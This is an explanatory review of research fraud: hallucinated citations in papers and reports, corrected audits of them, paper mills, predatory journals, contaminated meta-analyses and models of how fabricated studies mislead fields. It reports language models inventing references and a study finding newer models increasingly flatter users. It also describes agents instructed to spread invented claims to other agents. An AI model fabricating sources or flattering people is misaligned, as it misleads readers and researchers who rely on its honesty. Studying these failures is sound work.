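In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in those 50 surveys could not be traced, and took this as evidence that fabrication was endemic. A reader asked how the figure related to the paper's own breakdown of the failures. İlter then rechecked the data and in November published a replacement that withdrew the figure.

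In the first audit, İlter's software had read the references from PDF files. Extracting text from a PDF often loses the spaces between words, so a DOI would run into whatever followed it. The software looked up the whole string, got no result and recorded the identifier as hallucinated. Of 154 supposedly broken links, 116 had extra text attached and 33 were cut short. The software had also mistaken pieces of tables and captions for references, and had found no references in 16 of the 50 papers.

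For the second audit, İlter took 9,281 references from the papers' source files. He looked up each one by DOI and arXiv number where it had them, and searched two databases if that failed. He never treated a failed lookup as evidence that a work did not exist. He then reviewed the 326 doubtful cases by hand, with help from the AI model Claude. Of the 9,012 references that could be checked, 13 (0.14%) were fabricated. Nine of these were chimeric, and he couldn't trace the other four to anything. Four more cases remained unresolved, and counting them as fabricated would raise the rate only to 0.19%.

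The first audit flagged 939 citations, none of which was fabricated. The second audit found that 652 of them were to real works that İlter's software could confirm automatically, and that 208 matched no reference in the papers. The first audit also missed all 13 fabricated references, including four in a paper it could read.

Even the improved checks did badly on the chimeras:

- **Title search.** Eight of the 13 fabrications had titles close enough to a real one for the software to class them as partial matches, a category that consisted mostly of real works.
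- **Identifiers.** Two chimeras had the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted. One cited Self-Refine, a well-known method, with invented authors and extra words in the title. Anyone who followed the number would have found a real paper on Self-Refine.
- **Author comparison.** This flagged only two of the nine chimeras. It works only if the title search has found the right paper to compare with, and for five of them the search found nothing suitable.

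İlter found the chimeras by reading the entries. No second person checked his verdicts, and he based 280 of the 326 on his background knowledge and the records his software had found, without a separate search.

The correction doesn't discredit the other audits, because most of them guard against this kind of error. Zhao and colleagues also extracted many references from PDFs, but the same extraction errors occurred before 2023, so comparing against that baseline should account for them. Xu and colleagues checked their software's flags by hand and rejected 71% of them. Denny and colleagues started with 464 candidates and confirmed 30. A fabrication rate that comes from software without a baseline or manual check deserves very little trust.

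### A few in many papers, or many in a few

Zhao and colleagues conclude that fabricated references are spread thinly across the literature. On arXiv, the share of papers with no match for up to a tenth of their references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with no match for at least half rose by only 0.1 points. İlter concludes instead that fabricated references are concentrated in a few papers. In his audit of 50 papers, two contained 11 of the 13 fabrications and 46 contained none.

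İlter and Zhao and colleagues disagree less than it seems. The two worst papers in İlter's audit have 336 and 194 references, so their seven and four fabrications amount to about 2% of each list, and Zhao and colleagues would have counted both papers as lightly affected. İlter's audit is also too small to rule out Zhao and colleagues' rate of 0.39% for arXiv. His margin of error, 0.08% to 0.25%, assumes that each reference is an independent draw, but fabrications come in clusters, so one more careless author among the 50 could have changed the result considerably.

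Other audits suggest that many authors let one or two bad entries through, while a few leave most of the list to a chatbot. At NeurIPS, 92% of the affected papers had one or two fabricated references, and the remaining four papers had between four and 13. Topaz found one or two in 91% of affected papers, but also a paper in which 18 of 30 references appeared to be fabricated. One fabricated reference shows that the authors did not check that entry, but 18 give readers a reason to distrust the whole paper.

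### Carelessness and laundering

A fabricated reference launders a claim if it leads readers to rely on that claim. To judge whether this could have happened, one can delete the reference and see what evidence remains for the sentence that cited it.

The dental paper passes this test easily. Cabanac's preprint already existed, and in March 2026 the journal corrected the entry to point to it. A co-author, Brett Duane, told *Nature* that a language model had suggested the faulty entry and that the error did not affect the conclusions. Many fabricated references are probably harmless in the same way, because they accompany background statements that nobody disputes. They still show that an author cited something without opening it, but they don't give any claim undeserved standing.

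Retraction Watch reports that a librarian found that 12 of the 14 references in a Springer Nature article on managing bowel surgery did not exist. Without those 12, a surgeon would have almost no way of telling which of the article's recommendations rest on research. Reviews carry the greatest risk because the works they cite are their evidence. Topaz's team found that review articles had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers.

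The names in the entries may add to the effect. Zhao and colleagues estimate that real people named as authors in fabricated references have published 69% more than those named in comparable genuine references. A reader who recognises an eminent name may be less inclined to look the paper up. But nobody has measured how much readers' beliefs change, and İlter considers it an open question whether later authors copy chimeric references. Two papers that share a fabrication might each have got it from a chatbot. Xu and colleagues found that models repeat fabricated references across runs much less consistently than genuine ones, so copying is the more likely explanation when many papers share a fabrication.

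Official reports raise the same question with more at stake, since governments act on them. In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte gave the Australian government a partial refund, which Ansari puts at A$98,000, over a report with fabricated citations. A corrected version replaced the July original on 26 September. Willison (2025) quotes its note, which mentions errors in the citations and in the summary of a court case, and states that the changes do not affect the "findings and recommendations".

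That defence may be true, but if the recommendations stand without the missing works, the references were not supporting them and only made the report look better researched. Officials who read the July version had no way of knowing this. For nearly three months, the references could have made the recommendations seem better supported than they were, whether or not the advice was sound.

### What newer models do

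On 28 November 2026 Retraction Watch ran the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past". The source was probably a Stanford study that had been in the news that week. In the Russian article *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more*, Gubailovsky (2026) reports that Owen Queen and a colleague selected 50 widely cited behaviours of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025. They gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviours had practically disappeared in the newer models, on average about 16 months after researchers first described them. The newest models hardly ever invented references.

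This is a large change from the 14% to 95% that Xu and colleagues measured in models from 2024 and 2025. Search tools are one likely reason. Tay describes how a research assistant program can make it almost impossible for the model to invent references. The program gives every document in its database a code, and the model writes only the code of the document it is using. Ordinary software then checks that the code exists and replaces it with the full reference, so the model never writes an author's name or a title. A chatbot that searches the open web lacks this protection and can still cite a nonexistent work that somebody else made up.

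Published papers will take longer to improve. Papers from early 2026 had a record rate of fabrication, but their authors had mostly used models from 2025, and none of these audits covers papers published after April 2026. Some authors will keep using older or cheaper models. Fabricated references already in print will remain until publishers remove them.

Better models will not solve the older problem of misquotation, which Zhao and colleagues believe is more common than fabrication. Misquotation is also much harder to detect, because someone has to read the source. Checking that a cited paper exists does not show whether its contents are invented. The bixonimania preprint had a title, a DOI and a working link, so every audit described here would have counted a reference to it as genuine.

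## Fabricated papers and the journals that publish them

The bixonimania preprint is a *fabricated paper*, one that exists but reports invented data or work. Researchers have always been able to invent data themselves, and they can now also buy a finished paper.

### Mills, brokers and editors

A *paper mill* is a business that produces fabricated or worthless papers and sells authorship on them. Its customers need publications for their careers but often lack the time or training to do the research. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 46.7% admitted to buying or selling papers, writing papers for others, or having others write theirs.

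The mill also has to get its papers published, preferably in a journal that the customer's employer recognises. *Brokers* arrange this, though some mills do it themselves. Either can send a paper to a complicit editor, a journal that hardly reviews submissions, or a journal that the mill controls.

Richardson and colleagues looked for traces of this cooperation in published papers. Two papers about different experiments should not contain the same image, but readers often report such duplicates on PubPeer, a website for comments on published research. The team used these reports to link 2,213 papers through 4,188 duplicates. Papers that shared images tended to appear at about the same time and from the same publishers, as one would expect if mills keep a stock of pictures and place papers in batches. Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the linked papers.

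The team also examined *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor who handled each article. For each of 18,329 editors, they tested whether more of the papers the editor accepted were later retracted, or drew PubPeer comments, than chance would explain. They flagged 45 people, some of them because the papers they submitted went unusually often to other flagged editors. The 45 made up 0.25% of the editors and handled 1.3% of the articles, but 30.2% of the retracted ones. Editors in one group, active between 2020 and 2023, sent most of their own papers to one another, and *PLOS ONE* has retracted more than half of the papers they accepted.

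The 30.2% is partly a product of the method, since editors could be flagged for accepting many papers that were later retracted. The journal may also have looked harder at these editors' papers after finding the first problems. Neither point explains why the editors kept handling each other's work, although *PLOS ONE* lets authors suggest an editor. Richardson and colleagues cannot tell whether a commercial mill was involved or the editors were doing each other favours.

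The Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), a broker, openly lists on its website the journals in which it guarantees publication. Archived copies of the site show 14 journals in January 2018 and 86 in March 2024. One of the listed journals, which covers HIV/AIDS care, has published an article about roasting hazelnuts. Many universities give credit only for papers in indexed journals, so a journal loses its value to customers when an index such as Scopus drops it. Scopus later dropped a third (13 of 39) of the indexed journals that ARDA listed in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all the journals in Scopus. In May 2021 ARDA removed a group of dropped journals from its site and then added new ones.

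### Predatory and hijacked journals

A *predatory journal* takes fees from authors while giving little or none of the peer review it advertises. Jeffrey Beall coined the term in 2010, but *Predatory Medical Journals in Patent Literature* (Hegedűs, Dadkhah and Dávid, 2025) notes that there is still no agreed definition. *Analyzing the citation impact of predatory journals in the health sciences* (Watson and Zhang, 2025) quotes one that begins with "entities that prioritize self-interest at the expense of scholarship" and then lists warning signs, including false information, a lack of transparency and aggressive solicitation of authors. The list ends with "and/or", so the definition doesn't specify how many of these signs a journal must show, or how badly.

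A sharper definition would still be hard to apply. The most important test is whether anyone seriously reviewed the papers, but outsiders can seldom see that, so they have to rely on indirect signs, such as a false impact factor on the journal's website. The quality of review also varies by degrees, and respectable journals publish some papers that nobody examined closely. Hegedűs and colleagues describe journals that look legitimate until Scopus indexes them and then publish in bulk for the fees. The available lists disagree too. Of 26 medical journals that Scopus had dropped since 2020 over publication concerns, Hegedűs and colleagues found only eight that public blocklists identified as predatory.

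The "predatory" label is therefore a weak guide for judging a particular claim. Honest researchers sometimes publish sound work in predatory journals, and paper mills also publish in mainstream ones. Springer Nature, Wiley and Elsevier together published 37% of the papers that shared images.

The term *hijacked journal* has two meanings. Hegedűs and colleagues use it for a journal whose website criminals have counterfeited. Richardson and colleagues use it for a once legitimate journal that has come under the complete editorial control of a paper mill. They suspect this of 17 of the 188 journals that ARDA has listed over the years. In both cases, customers get a paper under the name of a journal that earned its reputation honestly.

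### Growth and detection

Richardson and colleagues combined several expert collections into a list of 32,786 papers suspected of coming from paper mills. The number of suspected mill papers published each year has been doubling every 1.5 years, while the scientific literature doubles every 15 years. Retractions double every 3.3 years, so they are falling behind. Journals have retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers that the team could trace in OpenAlex, and the team estimates that only about a quarter will ever be retracted. Web of Science and Scopus each drop about a hundred journals a year, a tenth of the number that publish suspected mill papers.

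If volunteers have searched more intensively in recent years, some of the recorded growth reflects better detection, and the true growth rate may be lower. Richardson and colleagues accept that large-scale fraud may be older than it appears. But experts agree that most paper-mill papers remain undetected, so the recorded total is almost certainly too low.

The papers also cluster by topic. In six neighbouring areas of RNA biology, journals correct between 1.5% and 2.5% of papers. Retraction rates vary far more, from about 0.1% for papers on the gene-editing technique CRISPR to a peak of about 4% for papers on microRNAs in cancer. A researcher reviewing microRNAs in cancer is therefore much more likely to come across a fabricated paper than the average for all of science would suggest.

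### Mill papers in systematic reviews

*Citation contamination* occurs when otherwise legitimate work cites unreliable papers. Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, measured it in the life sciences. They searched the reference lists of 200,000 systematic reviews from 2013 to 2024 for the DOIs of the 10,409 retracted papers that Retraction Watch's database attributed to paper mills. After removing errors, they found 512 reviews that cited at least one of these papers.

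They then read these reviews to see how each had used the papers. A review counted as contaminated if it included a mill paper in a meta-analysis or cited one as supporting evidence in its results. They found 299 contaminated reviews, or 0.15%, which cited mill papers 385 times in total. Most relied on a single mill paper, but one used 13. For 124 of the 385 citations, the journal had already retracted the mill paper when the review came out.

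In January 2023 the US federal government cited one of the worst-affected reviews, with at least five mill papers, in a rule that added all types of uterine cancer to the list of health conditions related to the World Trade Center attacks. Tang and Cai do not show that the decision depended on the review, or that the review's conclusions depended on the mill papers, and officials may well have had enough evidence without the review. But the fabricated work was only two citations away from a federal rule, and anyone checking the rule's own references would have found a peer-reviewed systematic review.

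The 0.15% is a minimum because Tang and Cai could count only retracted papers that the database had attributed to a mill. If unretracted mill papers are as likely to end up in reviews as retracted ones, Richardson and colleagues' figure of 28.7% would raise the rate to about 0.5%, which still excludes mill papers that nobody suspects. The number of contaminated reviews fell from 105 in 2023 to 65 in 2024, probably because journals had not yet retracted many of the newer mill papers.

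Nobody knows how far the true rate of fabrication lies above the minimum. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor of medicine, cites an estimate that 5.8% of biomedical papers published in 2023 were entirely fake (IAI TV interview, *John Ioannidis*). Lacsina reports in *AI flags 250,000 cancer studies as scientists warn of fake research surge* that a screening tool found signs of mill production in about 250,000 cancer studies, though such signs are not proof. If just 1% of eligible studies were fabricated and each review drew 20 at random, about 18% of reviews (1 − 0.99²⁰) would contain at least one. That figure is probably too high for a 1% rate, because mill papers cluster in certain topics and careful reviewers exclude some weak studies. Still, a low rate of fabrication among papers can mean that a much higher share of reviews include a fabricated one.

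### Citations from other papers and from patents

Watson and Zhang counted citations to 25 medical journals whose publisher the US Federal Trade Commission had recognised as predatory. Of the 3,671 articles the journals had published, 1,151 (31.4%) had at least one citation in Web of Science. The 3,613 citing articles included 137 systematic reviews and seven practice guidelines, and 43% listed a funding source. The number of citing articles rose from 64 in 2014 to 665 in 2022, partly because there were more predatory articles to cite each year.

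Watson and Zhang describe an earlier study by Boulos and colleagues with a much less worrying result. Of 6,750 studies in systematic reviews from two Cochrane groups, only 55 (0.8%) came from journals that Boulos's team judged questionable or predatory. The two results are compatible, because nearly a third of one predatory publisher's articles can be cited somewhere and still make up a tiny share of the studies that careful reviewers include.

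Hegedűs and colleagues found 4,009 patents citing papers from the eight medical journals that both Scopus and the blocklists had rejected. The patents cited 1,592 of the journals' papers, 20 of which had been retracted. These figures are weak evidence of how much bad science reaches industry, because the researchers counted everything the journals had ever published, including papers from before any decline in standards. They also did not examine whether the inventors relied on the papers or mentioned them as background.

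Researchers do not seem to avoid fabricated papers in an ordinary journal. In *Metadata analysis of retracted fake papers in Naunyn-Schmiedeberg's Archives of Pharmacology*, Wittau and Seifert (2023) compared 12 fake papers with 733 others from the same journal. The fake papers received an average of 2.1 citations a year and the others 2.2. With only 12 fake papers, the margin of error for the difference is wide, from 0.7 fewer citations a year to 0.5 more, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. Some of the 733 may also be undetected fakes. Still, there is no sign that researchers who cited these papers could tell which were fake. The fake papers also cited an average of 2.6 papers that have since been retracted, against 0.1 for the others, possibly because paper mills cite their own products.

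### Whether contamination changes conclusions

A meta-analysis that includes a fabricated study can still reach the right answer if the genuine studies are numerous enough or the invented result agrees with them. Earlier studies of how much retracted work affects meta-analyses had conflicting results. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one study of 229 meta-analyses in which removing retracted work made no significant difference, and another of 22 in which it changed more than half of the results. In one case, removing two publications from a meta-analysis of the drug ivermectin eliminated its finding of fewer deaths from COVID-19.

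Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test, known as VITALITY, in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*. They identified 1,330 retracted randomised trials, in which researchers assign treatments by chance, and found 847 systematic reviews that had pooled data from at least one of them. These reviews contained 4,095 affected meta-analyses. The team first tried to reproduce each original result and succeeded for 3,902. They then removed the retracted trials and recalculated the results.

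| Change after removing the retracted trials | Share of meta-analyses |
|---|---|
| Direction of the effect | 8.4% |
| Statistical significance | 16.0% |
| Direction or significance | 20.6% |
| Both direction and significance | 3.9% |
| Size of the effect, by more than half | 15.7% |

In one meta-analysis of 19 trials, patients who took droperidol had a 36% higher risk of nausea than those who took granisetron. Sixteen of the trials were later retracted, and the remaining three show no clear difference. In 205 of the 4,095 meta-analyses, every trial had been retracted. Xu and colleagues treated these meta-analyses as a special case of a change in both direction and significance, so they may account for much of the 3.9%.

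The percentages apply only to meta-analyses that included a retracted trial. They also don't isolate the effect of false data. Removing any trial leaves less information, which can make a borderline result lose significance, and Xu and colleagues did not remove sound trials for comparison. They did separate retractions for data problems from retractions for other reasons. Significance changed in 15.7% of the meta-analyses in the first group and 16.0% in the second, and direction changed in 8.5% and 8.0%. If false data were the main cause, the first group should have changed more often. Some trials in the second group may have had undisclosed data problems, but much of the effect probably comes from pooling too few trials, since results based on fewer trials changed more often.

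VITALITY also does not measure the effect of paper mills specifically, since Retraction Watch attributed only 172 of the 1,330 trials (12.9%) to them. Xu and colleagues say that a retracted trial contaminates about three systematic reviews on average, but this average covers only the 312 trials that at least one of the reviews had used and excludes the 1,018 that none had used.

The team also found 157 clinical guidelines and similar documents that drew on the 68 most affected reviews. The effect on their advice varies. The guideline that cited the droperidol review did not use its result about nausea. More seriously, a 2019 guideline on unexplained infertility advised that letrozole and similar drugs offer no benefit over clomiphene, citing a review in which one of four trials on a particular outcome was later retracted. When that trial is excluded, patients on letrozole had slightly more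 dominant follicles. This might not change the advice, because patients want a baby rather than more follicles, but it does change the evidence behind it.

### Machine-written papers

Early machine-written papers were often easy to recognise. In 2024 Jutta Haider and colleagues found examples on Google Scholar by searching for stock phrases that ChatGPT had left in the text. That method now finds only papers by the most careless authors. In a Chinese article on AI-generated "meaningless research" in medical journals, Kang (2026) reports that research integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik thinks it is no longer possible to tell real papers from fake ones.

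Machine-written prose is also too common to be a useful warning sign. Monnerat (2026), in *Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI*, describes a study by Holzwarth and colleagues, who looked for shifts in word frequency in PubMed Central. They estimated that language models had contributed to the text of 77% of the papers from 2025, and 89% of those from December. The method can't distinguish a grammar correction from a discussion section written entirely by a chatbot, and neither shows whether the data are real.

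Mills and hurried researchers can also produce papers without inventing data. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 people every two years and publishes the results for anyone to download. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* observes that such a respected source gives a paper "instant credibility". The latest survey has over 700 variables, which can be paired in about 245,000 ways. Even if no two variables were related, roughly 12,000 pairs would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. A program can find these pairs quickly, and a language model can write a paper about each.

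In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) collected 341 NHANES papers that each linked a single factor to a health condition. About four were published a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Many authors had used only some of the available years of data without explaining why, which would allow them to choose the years that gave a significant result.

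Twenty-eight of the papers linked something to depression, and each treated its own test as the only one. Suchak and colleagues corrected for this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli method, which limits the expected share of false findings among those that a researcher accepts. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and adjusts them upwards. For *m* tests, the basic adjustment to the p-value at rank *k* is

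adjusted p = p × m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / k

With 28 tests, the sum in brackets is about 3.93. A link with inflammatory bowel disease had a p-value of 0.002 and ranked 13th, so its adjusted value is 0.002 × 28 × 3.93 / 13 ≈ 0.017, which is still significant. Muscle mass, with a p-value of 0.008, tied for 14th and 15th place. Using rank 15 gives an adjusted value of 0.059, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Only 13 of the 28 findings remained significant. The evidence for the other 15 is weaker than it appears in the papers, though they may still be true. The correction may even be too lenient, because it leaves out any tests that researchers ran and never published.

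Repetition makes the problem worse. In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (2025), Maupin, Suchak and colleagues found 411 NHANES papers that repeated another paper's pairing of factor and condition, with only small changes such as a different range of years. The number of these papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. Six papers in one year linked the same diet and lifestyle score to chronic kidney disease. All six drew on the same survey, though a reader might take them for independent confirmations. Maupin and colleagues also showed that a language model can reword a published paper well enough to pass a standard plagiarism check.

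A weaker analysis can be cited more often than a stronger one. People with low vitamin D are more likely to be depressed, but Diaz-Amaya and colleagues found that in the NHANES data this link disappears after accounting for diet quality and access to food. Maupin and colleagues identified three papers that reported the link without this adjustment. Those three had 30 citations between them, while the more thorough paper had two, so a reader who went by the number of papers or citations would choose the wrong answer. These raw counts don't account for the papers' ages, and one example can't establish a pattern.

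NHANES is only one of the affected sources. In *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026) used publication counts from 2014 to 2022 to forecast how many papers would use each of 36 health datasets over the next three years. For nine datasets, the actual count exceeded the forecast's margin of error. Together, these nine were used in 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than expected. Titles also became more alike. For one database of US death records and other health statistics, the share of titles with the word "trends" rose from 20% to 69%.

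General growth in research explains little of the rise that produced the 11,577 extra papers. The number of papers using the nine datasets tripled between 2022 and 2025, while the number mentioning genomics, which Spick and colleagues used for comparison, grew only 1.4-fold. But the team did not assess the extra papers individually, and not all of them are worthless. Honest researchers also work faster with AI, and a dataset can become popular for good reasons. The role of AI in the NHANES papers is also inferred, mainly from the timing.

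PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider studies based on NHANES alone, according to *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026). Kang reports that Frontiers rejected more than 12,000 manuscripts in 2025 for being simple queries of public data, over 3,000 of them based on NHANES. Maupin and colleagues suspect that such restrictions may have diverted low-quality submissions elsewhere without reducing their number.

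## How many false papers it takes to mislead a field

Fabricated papers are a small minority in most fields. Whether they can still lead a field to accept a false claim depends on how many genuine studies test the claim and how many of those are published. Mathematical models give a rough estimate of how many fabricated papers it takes.

### Belief as a random walk

In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016) modelled how a research community comes to accept or reject a claim. Researchers test the claim one study at a time, and each result is either positive, supporting the claim, or negative. Every positive result is published, but only a fraction of the negative ones are, because authors don't write them up or journals don't want them. After each published result, readers update their belief using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for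 revising a probability given new evidence. They know the tests' error rates but don't know that negative results are missing. The process stops when belief reaches an upper threshold, such as 99.9%, where the community treats the claim as fact, or a matching lower threshold, where it rejects the claim.

The steps are simplest in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that readers give the claim. On this scale 50% is 0, 90% is 2.2 and 99.9% is 6.9. Each published result then moves belief by a fixed amount:

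positive result: ln(power / false-positive rate)

negative result: ln((1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate))

*Power* is the chance that a test detects a real effect. Belief moves up and down by these steps in a partly random order, a process called a *random walk*.

In Nissen and colleagues' model, the community accepts nearly all true claims. Whether it also accepts false ones depends mainly on how many negative results are published. With a 5% false-positive rate, 60% power and strict thresholds, the community would probably accept a false claim unless negative results were at least a fifth as likely as positive ones to be published.

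### A worked example

Suppose tests have a 5% false-positive rate and 80% power. Each published positive then adds ln 16 = 2.77 to the log-odds that a claim is true, and each published negative subtracts 1.56. A community that starts out 50% confident in a claim and accepts it at 99.9% needs only three positives in a row. Honest researchers testing a false claim would get three positives in one of every 8,000 sets of three tests (0.05³), but a paper mill can produce them on demand. If the community accepts claims at 90%, one positive paper is enough.

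Usually, genuine studies of the claim appear as well. If the claim is false, 100 genuine tests produce on average five positives and 95 negatives. With ρ for the share of negatives that come out, the average change in log-odds per test is

0.05 × 2.77 − 0.95 × ρ × 1.56 ≈ 0.139 − 1.48ρ

The average change in belief per test is zero when about 9% of negative results are published (ρ ≈ 0.09). Below that, further research strengthens belief in the false claim even without fabrication. If half of negative results are published, belief falls by an average of 0.60 per test. Each fabricated positive paper raises it by 2.77, so fabricators have to add 0.60/2.77 ≈ 0.22 papers per genuine test to cancel the fall, and any more than that makes belief rise.

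| Negatives published | Drift per genuine test | Fabricated positives that cancel it, per 100 genuine tests | Their share of all papers on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +0.06 | none needed | – |
| 10% | −0.01 | 0.3 | 2% |
| 20% | −0.16 | 6 | 19% |
| 50% | −0.60 | 22 | 29% |
| 100% | −1.34 | 48 | 33% |

In the 50% row, a false claim that starts at even odds has less than a 1% chance of acceptance without fabricated papers and a roughly even chance with 22 of them per 100 tests. A share of 29% is far above the contamination rates measured for whole literatures, but it is easy to reach when only a handful of papers address a claim.

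The publication rate matters more than anything else in this table, and the best evidence on it comes from drug trials, which companies have to register. Nissen and colleagues cite an analysis of antidepressant trials in which 37 of 38 positive trials were published as positive. Of 24 negative trials, only three were published as negative, and another five were reworded and published as positive. If tests of a false claim were published at the same rates, 100 of them would yield about 25 published positives and 12 published negatives. Belief in the claim would then rise quickly, even though nobody had fabricated any data.

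*P-hacking*, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result, can also mislead a field. If it raises the real false-positive rate to 25% while readers still assume 5%, belief in a false claim tends to rise unless researchers publish at least about 59% of negative results. In this model, a p-hacked positive result has exactly the same effect as a fabricated one.

Requiring more evidence before accepting a claim can make a field more likely to accept a false one, if the evidence moves belief toward it on average. A higher threshold takes more evidence to reach, so the outcome depends less on luck and more on that average direction.

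A more effective protection is that negative results become more interesting, and so easier to publish, once most people believe the claim. Nissen and colleagues give the example of a hypothesis in evolutionary biology that linked bodily symmetry to mating success. The first papers all strongly supported it, but negative findings later appeared in growing numbers. When they added this effect to the model, false claims gained acceptance much less often. A fabricator would start near the top of the table and have to work through the lower rows as belief rose. This protection depends on somebody still testing the claim.

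The model leaves out other ways a field might avoid or correct a false claim. Researchers may lose interest in a claim with mixed results and never settle it, and an accepted falsehood may eventually conflict with other findings. Nissen and colleagues intend the model for minor facts that rest on one or two dozen studies. They say it does not apply to conclusions such as human-caused climate change, which have survived a huge amount of research and well-funded opposition.

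### Misleading people with real results

A campaign can mislead people without any false papers. In the 1950s American tobacco companies set up a committee to find, fund and promote research that cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. In 1954 it sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a network model to test how well this strategy could work.

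In the model, scientists compare an old treatment that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often, though nobody knows at first that the new one is better. In each round, scientists who favour the new treatment test it and share the results with the colleagues they are linked to, and everyone updates their beliefs with Bayes' rule. Policymakers do no research and start out sceptical of the new treatment. They hear from some of the scientists and from a propagandist, who sees all the results and passes on only those that happen to favour the old treatment.

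In many of the conditions Weatherall and colleagues tried, the scientists correctly settled on the new treatment while the policymakers became almost certain that the old one was better. The policymakers had seen a biased selection of genuine results.

The propagandist depends on small studies. If the new treatment works 55% of the time, a study of ten patients has a 26% chance of showing it work less than half the time, so 20 scientists produce about five misleading results per round. The chance falls to 13% with 100 patients per study and to less than 0.1% with 1,000.

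In a second version, the propagandist runs honest experiments but publishes only the ones with the desired result. Again, small studies work best. With 1,000 patients, the propagandist could run 1,000 one-patient studies and report only the 450 or so failures, whereas one study of all 1,000 would almost certainly favour the new treatment.

Weatherall and colleagues replaced the propagandist with a neutral journalist who reported one result for each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but often much more slowly than when the journalist picked two results at random.

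The paper concludes that outright fraud is often not worth the risk, because selecting from real results is cheaper and harder to detect. This is convincing for an industry that wants to influence the public, but it doesn't apply to paper mills, which get paid whether or not anyone believes their papers.

Selective sharing also happens without a central organiser. Tech Policy Press' *Addressing the dangers of misrepresenting scientific evidence online* describes an analysis of five million tweets about masks, in which people on opposing sides promoted some studies and disparaged others until each side had its own apparent body of evidence. However, tweets don't show what their readers came to believe.

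### Sceptical readers and repeated evidence

In Nissen and colleagues' model, readers give every paper the same weight wherever it appears, but real readers trust some journals more than others, and they have some reason to. Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019), in *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, compared published claims about how drugs affect genes with a large set of experiments run by robots, and found that claims from more prominent journals held up more often.

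To see how much this scepticism helps, suppose that readers think one in five papers in a weak journal is a fabricated positive. Under the assumptions of the worked example, a positive result there multiplies the odds by

(0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2) = 3.5

instead of 16, and adds only 1.25 to the log-odds. If all the fabricated papers appear in such journals and the genuine ones elsewhere, it takes six fabricated papers in a row to gain acceptance instead of three, and 48 per 100 genuine tests to cancel the drift instead of 22. So scepticism roughly doubles the fabricator's work. It also penalises honest authors who publish in weak journals, and gives no protection against fabricated papers in respected ones.

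Readers could also allow for unpublished negative results. If they knew that only half were published, they would give positive results less weight and negative results more, and it would take about 40 fabricated papers per 100 tests to cancel the drift. But researchers can seldom tell how many negative results in their field are unpublished.

Repeated evidence has the opposite effect. The model counts each paper as a new test, but several papers may report the same data, as the six NHANES papers on kidney disease did. Counting those as six independent tests would add 16.6 to the log-odds instead of the correct 2.77. In Weatherall and colleagues' model, some policymakers make this mistake because they hear the same result from both a scientist and the propagandist. When the researchers prevented this double counting, the propagandist had less influence but could still mislead policymakers.

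AI programs that read and write for one another may be especially vulnerable to false claims. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) set up groups of language-model agents that exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a simulated web. They instructed a few agents, the fabricators, to promote one of 540 invented claims. Any other agent that accepted the claim published an article supporting it, which the rest could find and treat as evidence. In the worst case, 96% of the other agents accepted the claim, and acceptance barely fell after the fabricators stopped promoting it.

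Acceptance stayed high even when the agents that believed the claim published nothing, so the fabricators' own messages and articles were evidently enough. The agents also could not test the claims themselves, so the experiment resembles a field in which nobody repeats the work.

### Small specialities

In the worked example, misleading a field takes more fabricated papers when a claim has had more genuine tests. If half the negative results are published, it takes about 22 fabricated papers for a claim with 100 genuine tests and one for a claim with five. A fabricator with a fixed number of papers will therefore do the most damage to claims that few people study.

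Danchev and colleagues examined 51,292 claims about drugs and genes and found that 89% of them each came from only one paper. In the example, one positive paper raises belief in a claim from 50% to 94%. If no other paper tests the claim, no published result would lower that belief.

Byrne, Grima and colleagues (2019), in *The Possibility of Systematic Research Fraud Targeting Under-Studied Human Genes*, raised the concern that fraud might concentrate on little-known genes. According to the medical news site the limbic, they argue that few people have the expertise to check work on such genes, and that false information does most harm where little else is known. In a later review, *Protection of the human gene research literature from contract cheating organizations*, Byrne, Park and colleagues (2022) add that a paper mill can reuse one template many times because there are about 40,000 human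 genes. A junior researcher who fails to reproduce a fabricated result is unlikely to publish the failure.

Byrne and colleagues' evidence shows that the problem is widespread in gene research, but not that fraud is more common for obscure genes. Software and manual checks of more than 11,700 articles found 712 that misidentified the genetic sequences used in the experiments. These sequences supposedly targeted 365 protein-coding genes and 120 non-coding RNA genes. Some of the errors are probably honest, and Byrne and colleagues acknowledge that there is little research on paper mills.

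The VITALITY study of retracted trials is better evidence that small bodies of research are fragile. When Xu and colleagues removed the retracted trials, the odds that the effect would change direction were 2.6 times as high for meta-analyses of ten studies as for those of 20 or more. About 85% of the affected meta-analyses contained only one retracted trial, so a single bad paper was often enough. But even a large speciality may have only a few trials on a particular question.

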